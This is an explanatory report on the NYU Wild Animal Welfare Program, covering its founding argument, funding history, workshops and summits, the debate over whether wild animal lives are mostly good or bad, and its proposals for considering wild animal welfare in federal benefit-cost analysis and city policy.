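# The NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program and the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy

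## What the program is, why it was founded and who pays for it

The NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program is a research and outreach program at New York University that studies how well the lives of free-living animals go and how people could treat those animals better. It is part of the Department of Environmental Studies, where both of its directors work. Becca Franks studies animal behaviour, and Jeff Sebo is a philosopher. They announced the program at the end of September 2022 and launched it publicly on 27 January 2023. In *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, Cameron calls it the world's first academic program devoted to wild animal welfare. Cameron heads Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that supports scientific research on the subject.

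### Individuals and species

The program defines a wild animal as one that lives autonomously from humans and is not domesticated, farmed or a companion. Wild animals can live near people, so a squirrel in a city park counts. *Wild Animal Welfare in Local Policies on Land Use* (White, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from the program and NYU's law school, defines welfare as the biological, behavioural and mental functioning of an individual animal, on a range from generally negative to generally positive.

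Sentience is the capacity to consciously experience positive and negative states such as pleasure and pain. White and colleagues hold that any sentient being merits consideration for its own sake, so it matters which beings are sentient. They count all vertebrates and many invertebrates (octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and insects) as either sentient or likely enough to be, but they also cite a review in which Benjamin Diggles and colleagues question the evidence for sentience in fishes and aquatic invertebrates. Sebo's chapter *Wild animal ethics*, which predates the program, makes finer distinctions. It gives vertebrates a strong chance of having both sentience and agency (the ability to set and pursue goals), many invertebrates such as molluscs at least a moderate chance, and others such as arthropods, the group that includes insects, at least a weak one.

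Conservationists, by contrast, try to maintain biodiversity, meaning genetic variety within a species, the variety of species in an ecosystem and the variety of ecosystems. The two aims often overlap. Traffic noise, for example, can harm both individual animals and the local mix of species. But the aims can also differ, as with window glass, which can kill individual birds even where it doesn't threaten biodiversity. Birds struggle to see glass and fly into it, and the National Park Service, in *Bird Safe Glass*, estimates that about one billion birds die this way each year in the United States. Dots or stripes no more than two inches apart make a pane visible to birds.

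If a city required such glass on its buildings, birds that would otherwise have hit the windows would escape injury, pain and death. That would improve their welfare whatever happened to the population. White and colleagues point out that the rule might still have no measurable effect on the health of any bird species, the number of species in the area or the ecosystem, so an assessment based only on those measures would show no gain.

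Ornithologists disagree about how much collisions with glass affect bird populations. In RICS's *Tall buildings should not kill birds*, David Noble of the British Trust for Ornithology says that populations face far more serious threats, and that winter weather or a dry summer can easily change bird numbers by 20% from one year to the next. He still advises architects to consider treating the glass. Daniel Klem, an ornithologist at Muhlenberg College, told BuildingGreen that bird populations cannot withstand such steady losses, because windows kill the strongest birds as well as the weakest. If Klem is right, conservationists have their own reason to want the glass treated. Whether or not he is right, a single city where the effect on the population is too small to detect is enough to support the distinction.

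Sometimes the two aims conflict. In a 2024 talk for the NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program, Natalie Jacewicz, a law professor at the University of San Diego, pointed out that US agencies shoot barred owls to reduce competition with northern spotted owls, and permit the killing of sea lions that eat endangered salmon. Sebo adds that if the members of a species mostly have bad lives, population growth may be good for the species but bad for the animals in it. Even if their lives are good, growth can raise total welfare while lowering the average.

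### The founding argument

The program justifies its work by scale, neglect and tractability, the tests that effective altruists (people who try to direct money and work to where they do the most good) commonly use to compare causes. On scale, it says that most animals are still at least partly free and wild, and that trillions of them suffer each year from farming, fishing, deforestation, development and climate change. It says countless more suffer from hunger, thirst, illness and injury, even in well-preserved habitats.

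Sebo's chapter compares the total welfare of wild animals with that of humans and domesticated animals. Billions of humans and domesticated animals are alive at any time, along with quintillions of wild animals. If only 1% of the wild animals have any welfare at all, and those have on average 1% as much as a human or a domesticated animal, then one quintillion (10^18) wild animals have as much welfare as 10^14 humans or domesticated animals. That is still a thousand times the total for even a hundred billion humans and domesticated animals. The conclusion holds even if either percentage is far off, but the count reaches quintillions only by including insects and other tiny invertebrates, the animals whose sentience is least certain. The case for scale is much weaker for a reader who puts their chance of sentience at nearly zero, or who declines to multiply tiny chances by enormous numbers,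 though wild fishes, birds and mammals would still count.

The welfare of individual wild animals is neglected because it falls between two established fields. Most research and policy on animal welfare concerns domesticated animals, and most environmental research and policy concerns species and ecosystems. White and colleagues found evidence of this gap in both fields. Scientists developed the common methods for scoring welfare mainly for farmed animals and captive animals in research, and may have trouble applying them to wild animals. The biodiversity plans of Toronto, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Singapore do not mention animal welfare.

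Tractability is the weakest part of the case, and the program claims only that the problem is "potentially tractable". It concedes that improving welfare at scale is difficult now because natural systems are complex and people have limited knowledge, power and political will. It draws hope from history: "Many changes that seem impossible beforehand also seem inevitable after the fact." But this describes only changes that happened, and nobody keeps a list of the reforms that seemed impossible and proved to be, so it is little help in judging the odds of a change that hasn't happened yet.

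White and colleagues make a more modest and more persuasive case. They accept that researchers cannot yet estimate the net effects of most policies on wild animals, and that attempts to help may fail or backfire. But researchers can estimate some effects of some policies on some animals with some confidence, and leaving existing policies alone also carries risks. This supports research and cautious trials, but not yet large interventions in nature, which the program has not asked for.

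### Three questions

The program focuses on three questions: what wild animals are like, how humans and wild animals interact, and how people can improve those interactions at scale. Sebo's chapter discusses each question and explains why it is difficult.

Questions about what wild animals are like are partly scientific and partly philosophical. Sebo asks which animals have welfare and how much they have. Some researchers estimate the amount using physical proxies such as the number of neurons, but these estimates are only as reliable as the proxies. He also asks whether wild animals have lives worth living. Many species produce hundreds or thousands of young and leave them to fend for themselves, so the vast majority of wild animals die within days of birth. Sebo thinks there is a serious possibility that some would be better off in captivity and that some might be better off never existing,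 though he doesn't expect the same answer to hold for every species.

In discussing interactions, the chapter separates direct harm from indirect harm. People kill trillions of animals a year through deforestation, development, industrial fishing and agriculture. Climate change adds fires, floods and scarcity. Ecologists can count the species lost, but Sebo finds that we know very little about how the same changes affect individual animals. He guesses that small, short-lived animals may do better than large, long-lived ones, and generalists better than specialists. Whether such a shift would be good or bad depends on the previous question of how well the lives of small, short-lived animals go.

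Moral philosophers disagree about the third question. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, seem committed to reducing wild animal suffering whatever its cause and by any means that works. In principle, that could include killing predators or paving over habitats so that fewer animals are born to suffer. Rights theorists lean towards leaving wild animals alone, out of respect for their autonomy.

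Sebo argues that both positions soften in practice. A consequentialist must consider side effects. An animal saved today may die a worse death later, removing predators may disrupt a whole food web, and killing for the greater good may weaken the habits of compassion that any help depends on. A rights theorist usually accepts a duty to repair harm that one has caused. You may have no general duty to pull strangers out of ponds, but if you push someone in, even by accident, you must get them out. As human activity comes to affect every habitat, this duty applies to more and more wild animals.

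Sebo therefore expects both camps to agree on reducing the suffering that humans cause, if people can do so respectfully and effectively. He would start with mild steps: more research, fewer harmful activities, vaccines against diseases that pass between animals and people, safer windows, and crossings over and under roads.

The two camps agree on only part of the problem the program describes. They still differ over animals that starve in undisturbed forests, which are part of the program's case for urgency. Sebo replies that hardly any harm is now wholly natural, which narrows the disagreement without removing it. The program's focus on how people can improve their *interactions* with wild animals leaves room for scholars on both sides. Cameron counts this breadth as a strength. The program includes the sciences and the humanities, welfare and rights, and natural and human-caused harms,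 so a wider set of scholars can contribute.

### The launch and the people

The program was announced at the end of September 2022, according to *Environmental science profs launch Wild Animal Welfare Program* (2022), published on 17 October in NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News. Sebo told the paper that the program was in its initial phases that semester. Miller (2023), in *NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program Launch Event*, invited NYU's animal studies community to the "official launch" on Friday 27 January 2023, an in-person and online roundtable on how humans can improve their interactions with wild animals at scale. Daily Nous' *Wild Animal Welfare Program Launches at NYU* reported the launch to academic philosophers the same month.

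Franks earned a doctorate in psychology at Columbia University and then held a research fellowship in the Animal Welfare Program at the University of British Columbia. Her research covers animal behaviour, the welfare of fishes and other aquatic animals, and quantitative methods. Sebo earned a doctorate in philosophy at NYU in 2011 and worked in bioethics at the National Institutes of Health before returning to NYU. His book *Saving Animals, Saving Ourselves* came out in 2022, the year of the announcement. Franks and Sebo had already written together. *Jeff Sebo, curriculum vitae* (Sebo, 2026) lists two 2018 commentaries they wrote with Alexandra Horowitz, one on emotion in dogs and the other on whether fishes feel joy. Sebo also directs NYU's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which began as a program in October 2022.

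Sofia Fogel (2023), the program's first coordinator, named nine faculty affiliates when she announced the launch, including the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, the philosopher Dale Jamieson, the sociologist Colin Jerolmack and the primatologist Christine Webb, then at Harvard and later at NYU. Audrey Becker had taken over as the contact for the program's events by its 2025 summit (NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program, *Call for Expressions of Interest*).

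### Who pays

The money came before the announcement. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program* (2022) dates the first grant to August 2022 and gives its purpose as workshops and other work to build an academic field. Sebo's curriculum vitae lists five grants up to March 2026:

| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $300,000 | The program |
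| 2023 | Animal Charity Evaluators | $25,000 | The program |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $200,000 | The program ("exit grant") |
| 2025 | The Navigation Fund | $267,000 | The program |
| 2025 | New York Community Trust | $200,000 | The WILD Lab |

The grants total $992,000, about half of it from Open Philanthropy. The last grant pays for the Wildlife Inclusive Local Development (WILD) Lab, the program's project on wild animals in cities. *Announcing the Wildlife Inclusive Local Development (WILD) Lab* (Becker, 2025) made the project public in May 2025. Another donor, Marc Rindner, funded the research for the 2024 policy brief.

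For years, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy mainly directed money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. On 14 June 2024, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), shared a statement from Good Ventures announcing that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. The foundation explained that rapid expansion had stretched it too thin, that each new cause took its leaders significant time and energy, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

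The statement did not name the sub-causes, but Cameron confirmed that wild animal welfare was one of them and that Good Ventures would no longer allow Open Philanthropy to fund it. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz said that his energy was limited and that he found it harder to devote to causes he wasn't convinced of. His example was insect welfare, which he contrasted with the welfare of chickens, cows and pigs. He thought he could be persuaded about insects but had not been yet. These reasons concern a donor's attention and confidence, and include no finding that the NYU program had done poor work and no argument that wild animals matter less.

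Open Philanthropy made its second grant in July 2024. It called this an "exit grant" for operational support, and according to Cameron the money funded the program until August 2025. The Navigation Fund, a young foundation that had not previously prioritized wild animals, then began funding the program. Cameron estimated its support at roughly $200,000 a year for another year and a half, which would last until about February 2027.

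Good Ventures has since reversed part of its decision. In an update of 1 October 2025, Berger wrote that the foundation would again consider grants on digital minds, another field it had declined to fund, along with some work on AI policy and a few smaller areas, but he did not list wild animals. Sebo's curriculum vitae of 1 March 2026 lists five new awards for 2026, four for the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy and one for a program on food, but none for the Wild Animal Welfare Program. The Navigation Fund planned to decide in late 2026 whether to support Open Philanthropy's former grantees through 2027. Cameron, writing about Wild Animal Initiative's own prospects, thought it would probably get a renewal for 2027 but probably not for 2028.

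## How the program builds an academic field: workshops, summits and public debates

A scholar who wants to study how well wild animals live has few senior colleagues, no textbook and no clear career path. The program tries to build the missing research community, which is called field-building, through workshops, a prize, summits and public lectures.

### From a list of questions to joint projects

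The program held its first research workshop on 10 and 11 February 2023, two weeks after the launch. Participants received two drafts in advance: a map of how the field's research questions connect, and a framework for ranking them. At the workshop they were to pick the most important questions and form working groups to pursue them. A new field has reason to start this way because some questions depend on others. For example, researchers cannot tell whether a vaccine improves foxes' lives without a way to measure their welfare. The program describes this plan on its events page but does not give the finished map, the ranking or the working groups there.

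Later that year the NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program offered a prize for graduate students and early-career researchers in any field. Each winner received $500 and a paid trip to New York to present a paper. The program asked for work based on non-invasive methods and suggested topics ranging from the moral standing of wild animals (whether they matter for their own sake) to what they need to live well.

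The five winners spoke in November 2023. Hira Jaleel is a lawyer who has helped draft animal welfare legislation in Pakistan, and Caitlin Cunningham studies how wildlife uses cities. Kristy Ferraro works on the ethics of conservation, Amelia Brackett Hogstad wrote a history of the Canada lynx in Colorado, and Andrew Sharo uses genomics to help manage threatened species. Catia Faria, a moral philosopher at the Complutense University of Madrid, gave the keynote. The prize went to papers already written, so it shows that the program could find scholars near its subject, but not that it caused new research.

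The summits had the more ambitious aim of developing joint projects. The program held two-day summits in June 2024 and July 2025 and scheduled a third for 25 and 26 June 2026. At the first two, it set aside one day for short talks and discussion and the next for small groups to work on project ideas. In its 2024 call, the program welcomed people from every field but particularly sought those in animal welfare or conservation science. It also named law and policy in 2025, and in 2026 it invited "other experts" as well as researchers. Support for early-career scholars shrank from travel and hotel funding in 2024 to what would probably be a modest stipend in 2026.

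The 2024 and 2025 calls listed the same eight questions. They covered how to measure welfare and compare it between species, what makes wild animals sick or kills them, the advantages and disadvantages of population control, and how welfare work fits with conservation. For 2026, the program replaced the list with its three founding questions and a fourth about priorities for the field. The new questions explicitly included evidence of sentience, including in invertebrates, and no longer mentioned population control, although the organizers said they would consider other topics. Their sample proposals also shifted toward urban animals, from elk in Yellowstone in 2024 to fertility control for city rodents in 2026.

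The fourth question is how the field should set research priorities, which participants in the February 2023 workshop had met to decide. Its return suggests that the first workshop did not settle it, although priorities can reasonably change in three years. The program does not appear to have published an account of what happened at the 2026 summit or which projects came out of it.

### Are wild lives mostly bad or mostly good?

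The program also holds public events. At one on 19 March 2025, two philosophers discussed whether wild animals' lives contain more suffering or more happiness, a question that affects almost everything else in the field. Oscar Horta of the University of Santiago de Compostela presented the pessimistic case, and Heather Browning of the University of Southampton, who has also worked as a zookeeper, presented the optimistic one. Both had already published their arguments.

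Horta (2010) points out in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* that most wild animals are very different from the adult elephants, tigers and gazelles that people tend to imagine. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs, but in a stable population, on average only two of the eggs a female lays in her life become adults.

Biologists call this strategy of having many young and giving them little care r-selection. The name comes from a standard equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), in which N is the size of the population, r is its rate of reproduction and K is the largest population its environment can support. K-selected animals, such as elephants, have few young and look after them. Invertebrates, fishes and amphibians are mostly r-selected, and they vastly outnumber all other animals.

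The equation covers only numbers, so Horta adds an argument about feelings. Many of the young die before they can feel anything. He argues that most of the rest starve or get eaten soon after they become conscious, so they die painfully and have almost no time for anything good. He concludes that there is far more suffering than happiness in nature.

Horta accepts that some of these animals may not be sentient and that their suffering is brief, but he thinks there are enough of them to outweigh both objections. He imagines a million cod in the Gulf of Maine, each laying two million eggs. He assumes that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that each young fish has a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, and that each suffers for only ten seconds. Every time the cod breed, the expected total is 200 billion seconds of suffering, or more than 6,300 years. This figure leaves out whatever the adult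 cod enjoy.

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) argue that most predators kill quickly and that shock may dull the pain. In one experiment, rats exposed to a cat became less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's own opioids reversed the effect. Browning and Veit also list pleasures that pessimists about wild animal welfare seldom count, such as eating, resting in a warm den, playing, exploring and, for birds, singing. Animals may also feel a mild underlying "joy of living", which could have evolved because an animal that enjoys being alive will try to stay alive.

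They also doubt that very young animals suffer much, because a brain capable of suffering requires a lot of resources and helps little if survival at that age is mostly luck. And they report that a theoretical argument for pessimism no longer holds. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model that seemed to show that suffering must exceed enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found a mathematical error in it, and the corrected model doesn't settle which is greater.

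Browning and Veit then rework the cod example for a single fish. Two million eggs give 200,000 seconds of suffering, about 2.3 days. The two survivors live about 16 years each. Even if the young suffer at the maximum of 100 and the adults' lives average only 0.1 above neutral, total happiness exceeds total suffering. Browning and Veit put the ratio at more than eight to one, but their inputs give about five to one. A larger flaw is that a cod in Horta's example lays two million eggs *each time* it breeds, whereas two survivors is the average for a whole lifetime. A female that spawned six times would leave six times as many dead young and still only two survivors, so suffering would exceed happiness.

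A simpler example, with made-up numbers, shows how easily the answer changes. An animal lays 1,000 eggs in her life. Two of the offspring survive to breed, and each lives for a year. Every hour has a score from −100 (the worst suffering) to +100 (the greatest happiness), and each hour of dying scores −100. Young that die before they become sentient score nothing.

| Case | Share of the 998 sentient at death | Time spent dying | Survivors' average hour | Total for the dying young | Total for the survivors | Balance |
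|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Half | 1 hour | +1 | −49,900 | +17,520 | −32,380 |
| Later sentience | One in ten | 1 hour | +1 | −9,980 | +17,520 | +7,540 |
| Quicker deaths | Half | 10 minutes | +1 | −8,317 | +17,520 | +9,203 |
| Better adult lives | Half | 1 hour | +3 | −49,900 | +52,560 | +2,660 |
| Later sentience, worse adult lives | One in ten | 1 hour | −1 | −9,980 | −17,520 | −27,500 |

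Any one of the three changes is enough to turn the starting case positive. One pleasant day for each of the 499 sentient young before it began to die would also be enough, since 24 hours at +3 each would add 35,928 points.

Using the scale also means assuming that one hour of dying cancels a hundred hours of mildly pleasant life, though nobody knows the true ratio. Rethink Priorities' *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare* (2024), a study of five organizations in the field, describes the same problem at one of them, Welfare Footprint. Its researchers sort pain into annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating, but they cannot say how many minutes of one kind equal a minute of another.

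Browning's case is therefore better as a criticism of Horta's confidence than as evidence that wild lives are good. The rat experiment concerns fear of a predator, so we can learn little from it about a young fish that starves. The joy of living is a plausible guess about evolution, but nobody has measured it. Browning and Veit largely accept this, saying that without data both sides are only relying on intuition. Data would not settle the whole dispute, because Horta also argued at the NYU event that we should prioritise preventing suffering when we are uncertain, which is a value judgement.

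Whether most wild lives are good or bad matters most for decisions that change how many animals exist. If most are bad, clearing a forest might be a kindness, an idea philosophers have called the "logic of the logger". If most are good, clearing it destroys a great deal of happiness. Treating a disease could help on either view. Horta doesn't call for large interventions now either. He wants debate, research and a challenge to speciesism, or prejudice against beings of other species. For now, the two sides can support much of the same research.

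### Killing some animals to protect others

US wildlife agencies already decide which animals should live. In the October 2024 talk mentioned earlier, Natalie Jacewicz treated the "removals" of barred owls and sea lions, meant to protect spotted owls and salmon, as symptoms of a gap in American environmental law. The law has no account of whether or how the interests of individual animals matter.

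Someone concerned with individual animals has to count each barred owl's death as a loss, and has no reason to value a spotted owl's life more because spotted owls are rare. Jacewicz proposed ways for agencies to give individual wellbeing more weight in removal decisions, and discussed whether tracking devices and cameras could let them manage animals one by one. Managers who knew which sea lions were eating the salmon might be able to spare the others, but protecting the salmon would still conflict with the welfare of the sea lions they shot.

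A month later, the biologist Marc Bekoff and the environmental scientist Matthew Hayek were more hopeful at another of the program's events. They discussed how conservationists could get better results by paying attention to animals' individual personalities and social lives. Where that works, caring for individual animals also helps their species. The approach is less helpful in the owl case, where the agency's method is killing.

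Two earlier lectures offered alternatives to adding up pleasure and pain. In September 2023, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka asked what it would mean to do politics *with* wild animals. Some theorists want human institutions to represent animals' interests, and others want people to treat wild animals as self-governing communities. He thought both ideas were important but incomplete, because both leave out how people and animals could make rules together for the places they share.

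The following month Martha Nussbaum defended a version of the capabilities approach, which focuses on whether each creature has a real chance to live a life characteristic of its species. On that view, a contented animal that can never move freely or be with its own kind may still suffer an injustice. Both theories are relevant to the removals, Kymlicka's to who has the authority to decide for the owls and Nussbaum's to what each owl loses.

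### What the activity has achieved

In a 2024 study for Rethink Priorities, Holly Elmore and William McAuliffe compared the NYU program with Wild Animal Initiative, Welfare Footprint, Animal Ethics and Animal Charity Evaluators. They used public documents to work out how each organization expected its activities to help animals, then interviewed leaders in April 2023 and asked them to correct the drafts in February 2024. At NYU they interviewed only Jeff Sebo. The study is therefore a good guide to what the program intended, but it came before all the summits and contains no evidence of their results. The interviewers also told the organizations that they were writing for Open Philanthropy, then the program's main funder.

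Elmore and McAuliffe put the program's budget at about $200,000 a year, compared with roughly $2.3 million for Wild Animal Initiative in 2023. They call the program's approach "big-tent" and note that it introduces the subject through the harm that people cause. They suggest that this keeps a prominent university program from seeming out of touch, and that newcomers who get used to thinking about individual animals might later care about natural harms too. Elsewhere in the study, however, they doubt that popular measures would lead people to care about natural harms, because people can support such measures without considering whether to alter nature.

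Sebo and Franks gave the interviewers some goals by which to judge the program. In the near term, it might help persuade New York's city government to adopt measures for wild animals. In the medium term, the wider movement could seek resolutions at the United Nations, and within about 50 years it should know how to help wild animals on a large scale. The 50-year goal is too distant to help a donor judge whether a summit was worth the money. They also named practical obstacles: too little money for the multi-year contracts that attract the best people, no ready teaching materials, and few senior academics to act as mentors.

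Faunalytics' *Understanding The Wild Animal Welfare Movement* summarizes the study for animal advocates and warns that five organizations may not represent the whole movement. The main criticisms apply to the five as a group. They concentrated on mammals and birds although other animals are far more numerous, they directed little of their outreach at non-academics, and none was developing the tools needed to help animals on a large scale.

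The program has since responded to the first two, at least in its choice of events. It hosted talks on insect law and insect welfare, and in November 2025 it brought Linda Rosenthal, a New York state legislator, to a panel on keeping wild animals as pets. It has also supported the Center for Wild Animal Welfare, a British policy group. Richard Parr, a former adviser to a UK prime minister, launched the group with the researcher Ben Stevenson in late 2025. The group wants officials to consider individual wild animals when making decisions about urban infrastructure, fertility control and pesticides.

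That work addresses the shortage of outreach to governments more directly than another academic workshop could. But the profile *The Center for Wild Animal Welfare* lists the NYU program among several supporters without specifying the kind or amount of support, so it is unclear how much credit the program deserves. Rethink Priorities, which had pointed out the shortage, is the new group's fiscal sponsor.

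The program's events page lists dozens of speakers but gives no attendance figures, and it doesn't identify any paper or grant that began at a workshop or summit. Some research that began at these events may not be published yet, since a study planned in June 2024 could easily take more than two years to reach print. To show that a summit had worked, the program would need to follow up with participants and count the projects they finished, ideally asking which ones would have happened anyway.

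The wider field is growing. According to Wild Animal Initiative's *A growing space for welfare at scientific conferences*, the Animal Behavior Society held its first welfare workshop in June 2024. Wild Animal Initiative's *Wild animal welfare research highlights* (2026) reports that its grantee Paula Serres-Corral published two papers in 2025 showing how to measure signs of welfare in lion faeces, a method that researchers can use on several free-ranging social carnivores. Browning and Veit called for this kind of result, but these papers came through Wild Animal Initiative, which funds studies directly.

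The NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program has begun to plan its own measurements. In a job advertisement for its urban wildlife project, the program describes a study that would use nest cameras and direct observation to record how birds and insects spend their time in and outside cities. The researchers want to estimate how much of that time is good or bad for the animals. Horta and Browning did not have this kind of information when they made their arguments.

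## Research and policy proposals for wild animals in cities

The program's policy work focuses on cities, although most wild animals live elsewhere. White and colleagues give practical reasons for this focus in the 2024 policy brief. Cities are already rebuilding streets, drains and roofs to cope with climate change, often with federal or state money, so officials can consider animals while the plans can still change. A measure that works in one city can spread to others and to higher levels of government. More animals may also move into cities as climate change strains their current habitats.

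Cities also suit the compromise that Sebo hopes for among philosophers. People built the windows and roads, so someone who would leave a forest alone can still accept a duty to make a city less dangerous for animals. White and colleagues list extra food, shelter in buildings, milder winters and fewer predators among the advantages of city life for animals, and poor-quality food, noise, dirty air, heat, traffic and accidental poisoning among the disadvantages.

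### Animals in federal benefit-cost analysis

The program's first policy proposal was federal. US agencies use benefit-cost analysis to judge regulations and to distribute some of the money that cities spend on adapting to climate change. They estimate a measure's benefits and costs to people, in dollars where possible, and subtract the costs from the benefits. In August 2023 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations for the White House, published draft guidance on including "ecosystem services", such as a wetland's protection against floods, in these analyses.

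The NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program and Guarini Center (2023) sent in a public comment on 18 September. (The Guarini Center, part of NYU's law school, also worked on the policy brief.) They asked for three changes:

- Agencies should recognise that harm to individual animals, as well as to species, can affect people.
- The guidance's tables of causal pathways, which trace how a rule might help or harm people, should cover individual animals' welfare, predators and more of the damage from intensive livestock farms.
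- Agencies should consider the welfare of animals for the animals' own sake.

Under the first request, an animal's suffering counts through its effect on people. The comment cites a lawsuit over elk in a national park, in which the plaintiff said that seeing emaciated, dehydrated elk had ruined her visits. That loss could occur even if the elk population as a whole was healthy. If, hypothetically, 50,000 visitors a year would each pay $4 to avoid such a sight, a plan that gave the elk enough water would have a benefit of $200,000 a year. People can also value an animal they never see, as when someone keeps a tree standing because a bird has nested in it.

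This method fits ordinary economics, but it measures how much people care about an animal, which may have little to do with how the animal's life is going. In one study the comment cites, Christopher Costello and colleagues found that a famous brown bear was worth about ten times as much to wildlife watchers as an ordinary one, but the famous bear doesn't suffer ten times as much when it is hungry. Under this method, the death of a poisoned rat inside a wall might count for nothing, or even as a benefit.

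The third request avoids that problem, but it leaves agencies without a dollar value to use. The program and the Guarini Center therefore suggested a "break-even" analysis, in which an agency calculates how much an unpriced effect would have to be worth to change its decision. In their example, Regulation A would bring net benefits of $1,000,001 but make 30 million cardinals suffer terribly. Regulation B would bring one dollar less and harm no animals. B is the better choice if sparing one cardinal is worth more than about three millionths of a cent.

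Almost anyone who gives birds any weight would choose B. But if the gap were $300 million, the threshold would be $10 a bird, and the agency would need some way to decide whether a cardinal's suffering matters that much. The comment acknowledges that good welfare comparisons between species, or even within one, are not yet feasible. It recommends that agencies describe welfare effects in words for now and follow the research on measuring them.

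The comment also points out that the Bureau of Land Management already describes the stress that individual wild horses suffer during its roundups. This is a useful precedent for including animals' experiences in official documents, but not for weighing them against money, because the descriptions appear in environmental assessments, which don't have to produce a net figure.

The Office of Management and Budget published the final version, *Guidance for Assessing Changes in Environmental and Ecosystem Services in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, on 28 February 2024. The office still defines ecosystem services as contributions to *human* welfare, and it tells agencies to concentrate on human welfare even when they describe effects in words. In the appendix, it mentions that windows and traffic kill animals, but treats these deaths as damage to species of commercial, recreational or public interest.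 The wildlife table includes none of the wording proposed in the NYU comment on individual animals, predators or conflict between people and wildlife.

The program and the Guarini Center had asked the government for an explanation if it rejected their third request, but they didn't get one. The office received 79 public comments and eight expert reviews and answered them in the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Ecosystem Services Guidance* (2024). That document discusses topics from greenhouse gases to double counting but doesn't mention animal welfare or the NYU comment. An agency could still count people's distress at seeing an animal suffer, since that is a change in human welfare, but the guidance doesn't suggest doing so.

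The office had based the guidance on two of President Biden's executive orders and designed it to accompany Circulars A-4 and A-94, the government's general manuals on benefit-cost analysis. President Trump then revoked both orders. He revoked one in the White House's *Unleashing American Energy*, and the Economic Policy Institute reports the other revocation in *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

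In early 2025, a further White House order required the office to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 along with "all accompanying appendices, guidelines, and documents". On 8 April, the office's director restored the 1992 version of the other manual in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). It is unclear whether the order's wording covers the ecosystem guidance, which is a separate document from Circular A-4. Wild animals lost little either way, because the guidance had never included their welfare.

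### What the policy brief proposes

The program developed its ideas at greater length in the brief, which came out in March 2024, and followed it with a panel in April. White and colleagues looked for measures that cities could adopt to benefit people and the climate and then adjust to help wild animals.

They use the Five Domains model to explain what helping an animal involves. The first four domains are nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions (including an animal's freedom to explore, choose and avoid threats). An assessor looks for good and bad conditions in each and considers how they probably feel to the animal. Those feelings make up the fifth domain, mental experience, which determines the animal's welfare.

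The brief applies the model to a house sparrow. Plenty of seeds (nutrition) may let the sparrow enjoy its food and feel full. Traffic pollution (environment) is linked to lighter chicks and damaged tissue, so the same bird may also feel unwell. Researchers can measure seeds, pollution and body weight, but they have to infer the feelings. White and colleagues don't give the sparrow an overall score or show how much good food would make up for bad air, but the example is enough for an official to choose which conditions to monitor.

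They suggest five ways to bring welfare into city government. The easiest is to add welfare to plans that cities already write. By 2018, 108 cities had a biodiversity plan or had included biodiversity in a wider plan. San Diego's climate plan aims to restore 350 acres of salt marsh and other wetland habitats but doesn't mention the animals that would live there. Cities could also extend their wildlife monitoring. Many surveys record only whether a species is present, but staff could record animals' body condition, disease, starvation and exposure to noise and heat.

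The next two suggestions are to appoint an official responsible for animals and to adopt a plan devoted to them. New York has a Mayor's Office of Animal Welfare. Amsterdam has a councillor for animal welfare and an Animal Agenda, which names the department responsible for each policy and sets aside money for it. Assigning responsibility matters because a general promise to consider animals is easy to ignore when no department has to carry it out.

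Finally, a city can pass an ordinance that keeps up with the science. New York's Local Law 15 defines bird-friendly materials by a standard that the American Bird Conservancy maintains. Builders in Madison, Wisconsin, challenged the city's bird-friendly glass rule in court, arguing that it was a building code requirement, which state law did not allow the city to add. A trial court upheld it as a zoning rule about design, and an appeals court did the same in 2023. White and colleagues advise other cities to draft their rules with that distinction in mind.

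The brief then covers six policy areas. The table gives one measure from each and the evidence that it helps animals.

| Area | Example of a measure | Evidence of a benefit to animals |
|---|---|---|
| Green infrastructure, such as rain gardens and green roofs | Lancaster, Pennsylvania, requires designers to consider the food and shelter that plants offer wildlife | Migrating birds feed, rest and nest on green roofs |
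| Tree canopy | Washington, DC, restricts the removal of trees more than 14 inches in diameter | Large trees support more animals and a greater variety of them |
| Ecosystems | Medellín, Colombia, developed 30 green corridors and planted 8,800 trees | Connected habitat may let animals move and forage more freely |
| Buildings | New York requires bird-friendly materials on 90% of new facades up to 75 feet | Collisions with glass injure and kill birds |
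| Lawns and open spaces | Washington, DC, banned gas leaf blowers | Noise can disturb foraging and communication |
| Roads | Concord, Massachusetts, built four wildlife underpasses beneath a road with 50,000 vehicles a day | About 32 species use the underpasses each year |

The evidence is strongest for glass and roads. Drivers hit at least one to two million animals a year in the United States, and we can recognize that a broken wing or a crushed leg is bad for an animal without a theory of animal minds. Deaths and injuries are direct harms to individuals, though they are only part of welfare.

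Researchers have found that noise changes how animals feed, move and communicate, and these changes could plausibly cause stress. These findings support making streets and lawns quieter in general, but they don't show how much a leaf blower ban would help a particular animal.

For most of the planting measures, White and colleagues infer better welfare from evidence about biodiversity or habitat. We can't tell from the number of nests on a green roof how many chicks starve in them, even if the birds that nest there have presumably found something they want. Similarly, a large tree can support many animals whose lives are short and painful. White and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematic evidence on whether animals fare better in restored habitats than in habitats that people have altered. Two of their other examples, Barcelona's network of green squares and Pontevedra's ban on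 most cars, were meant for people, and they say only that animals may benefit too.

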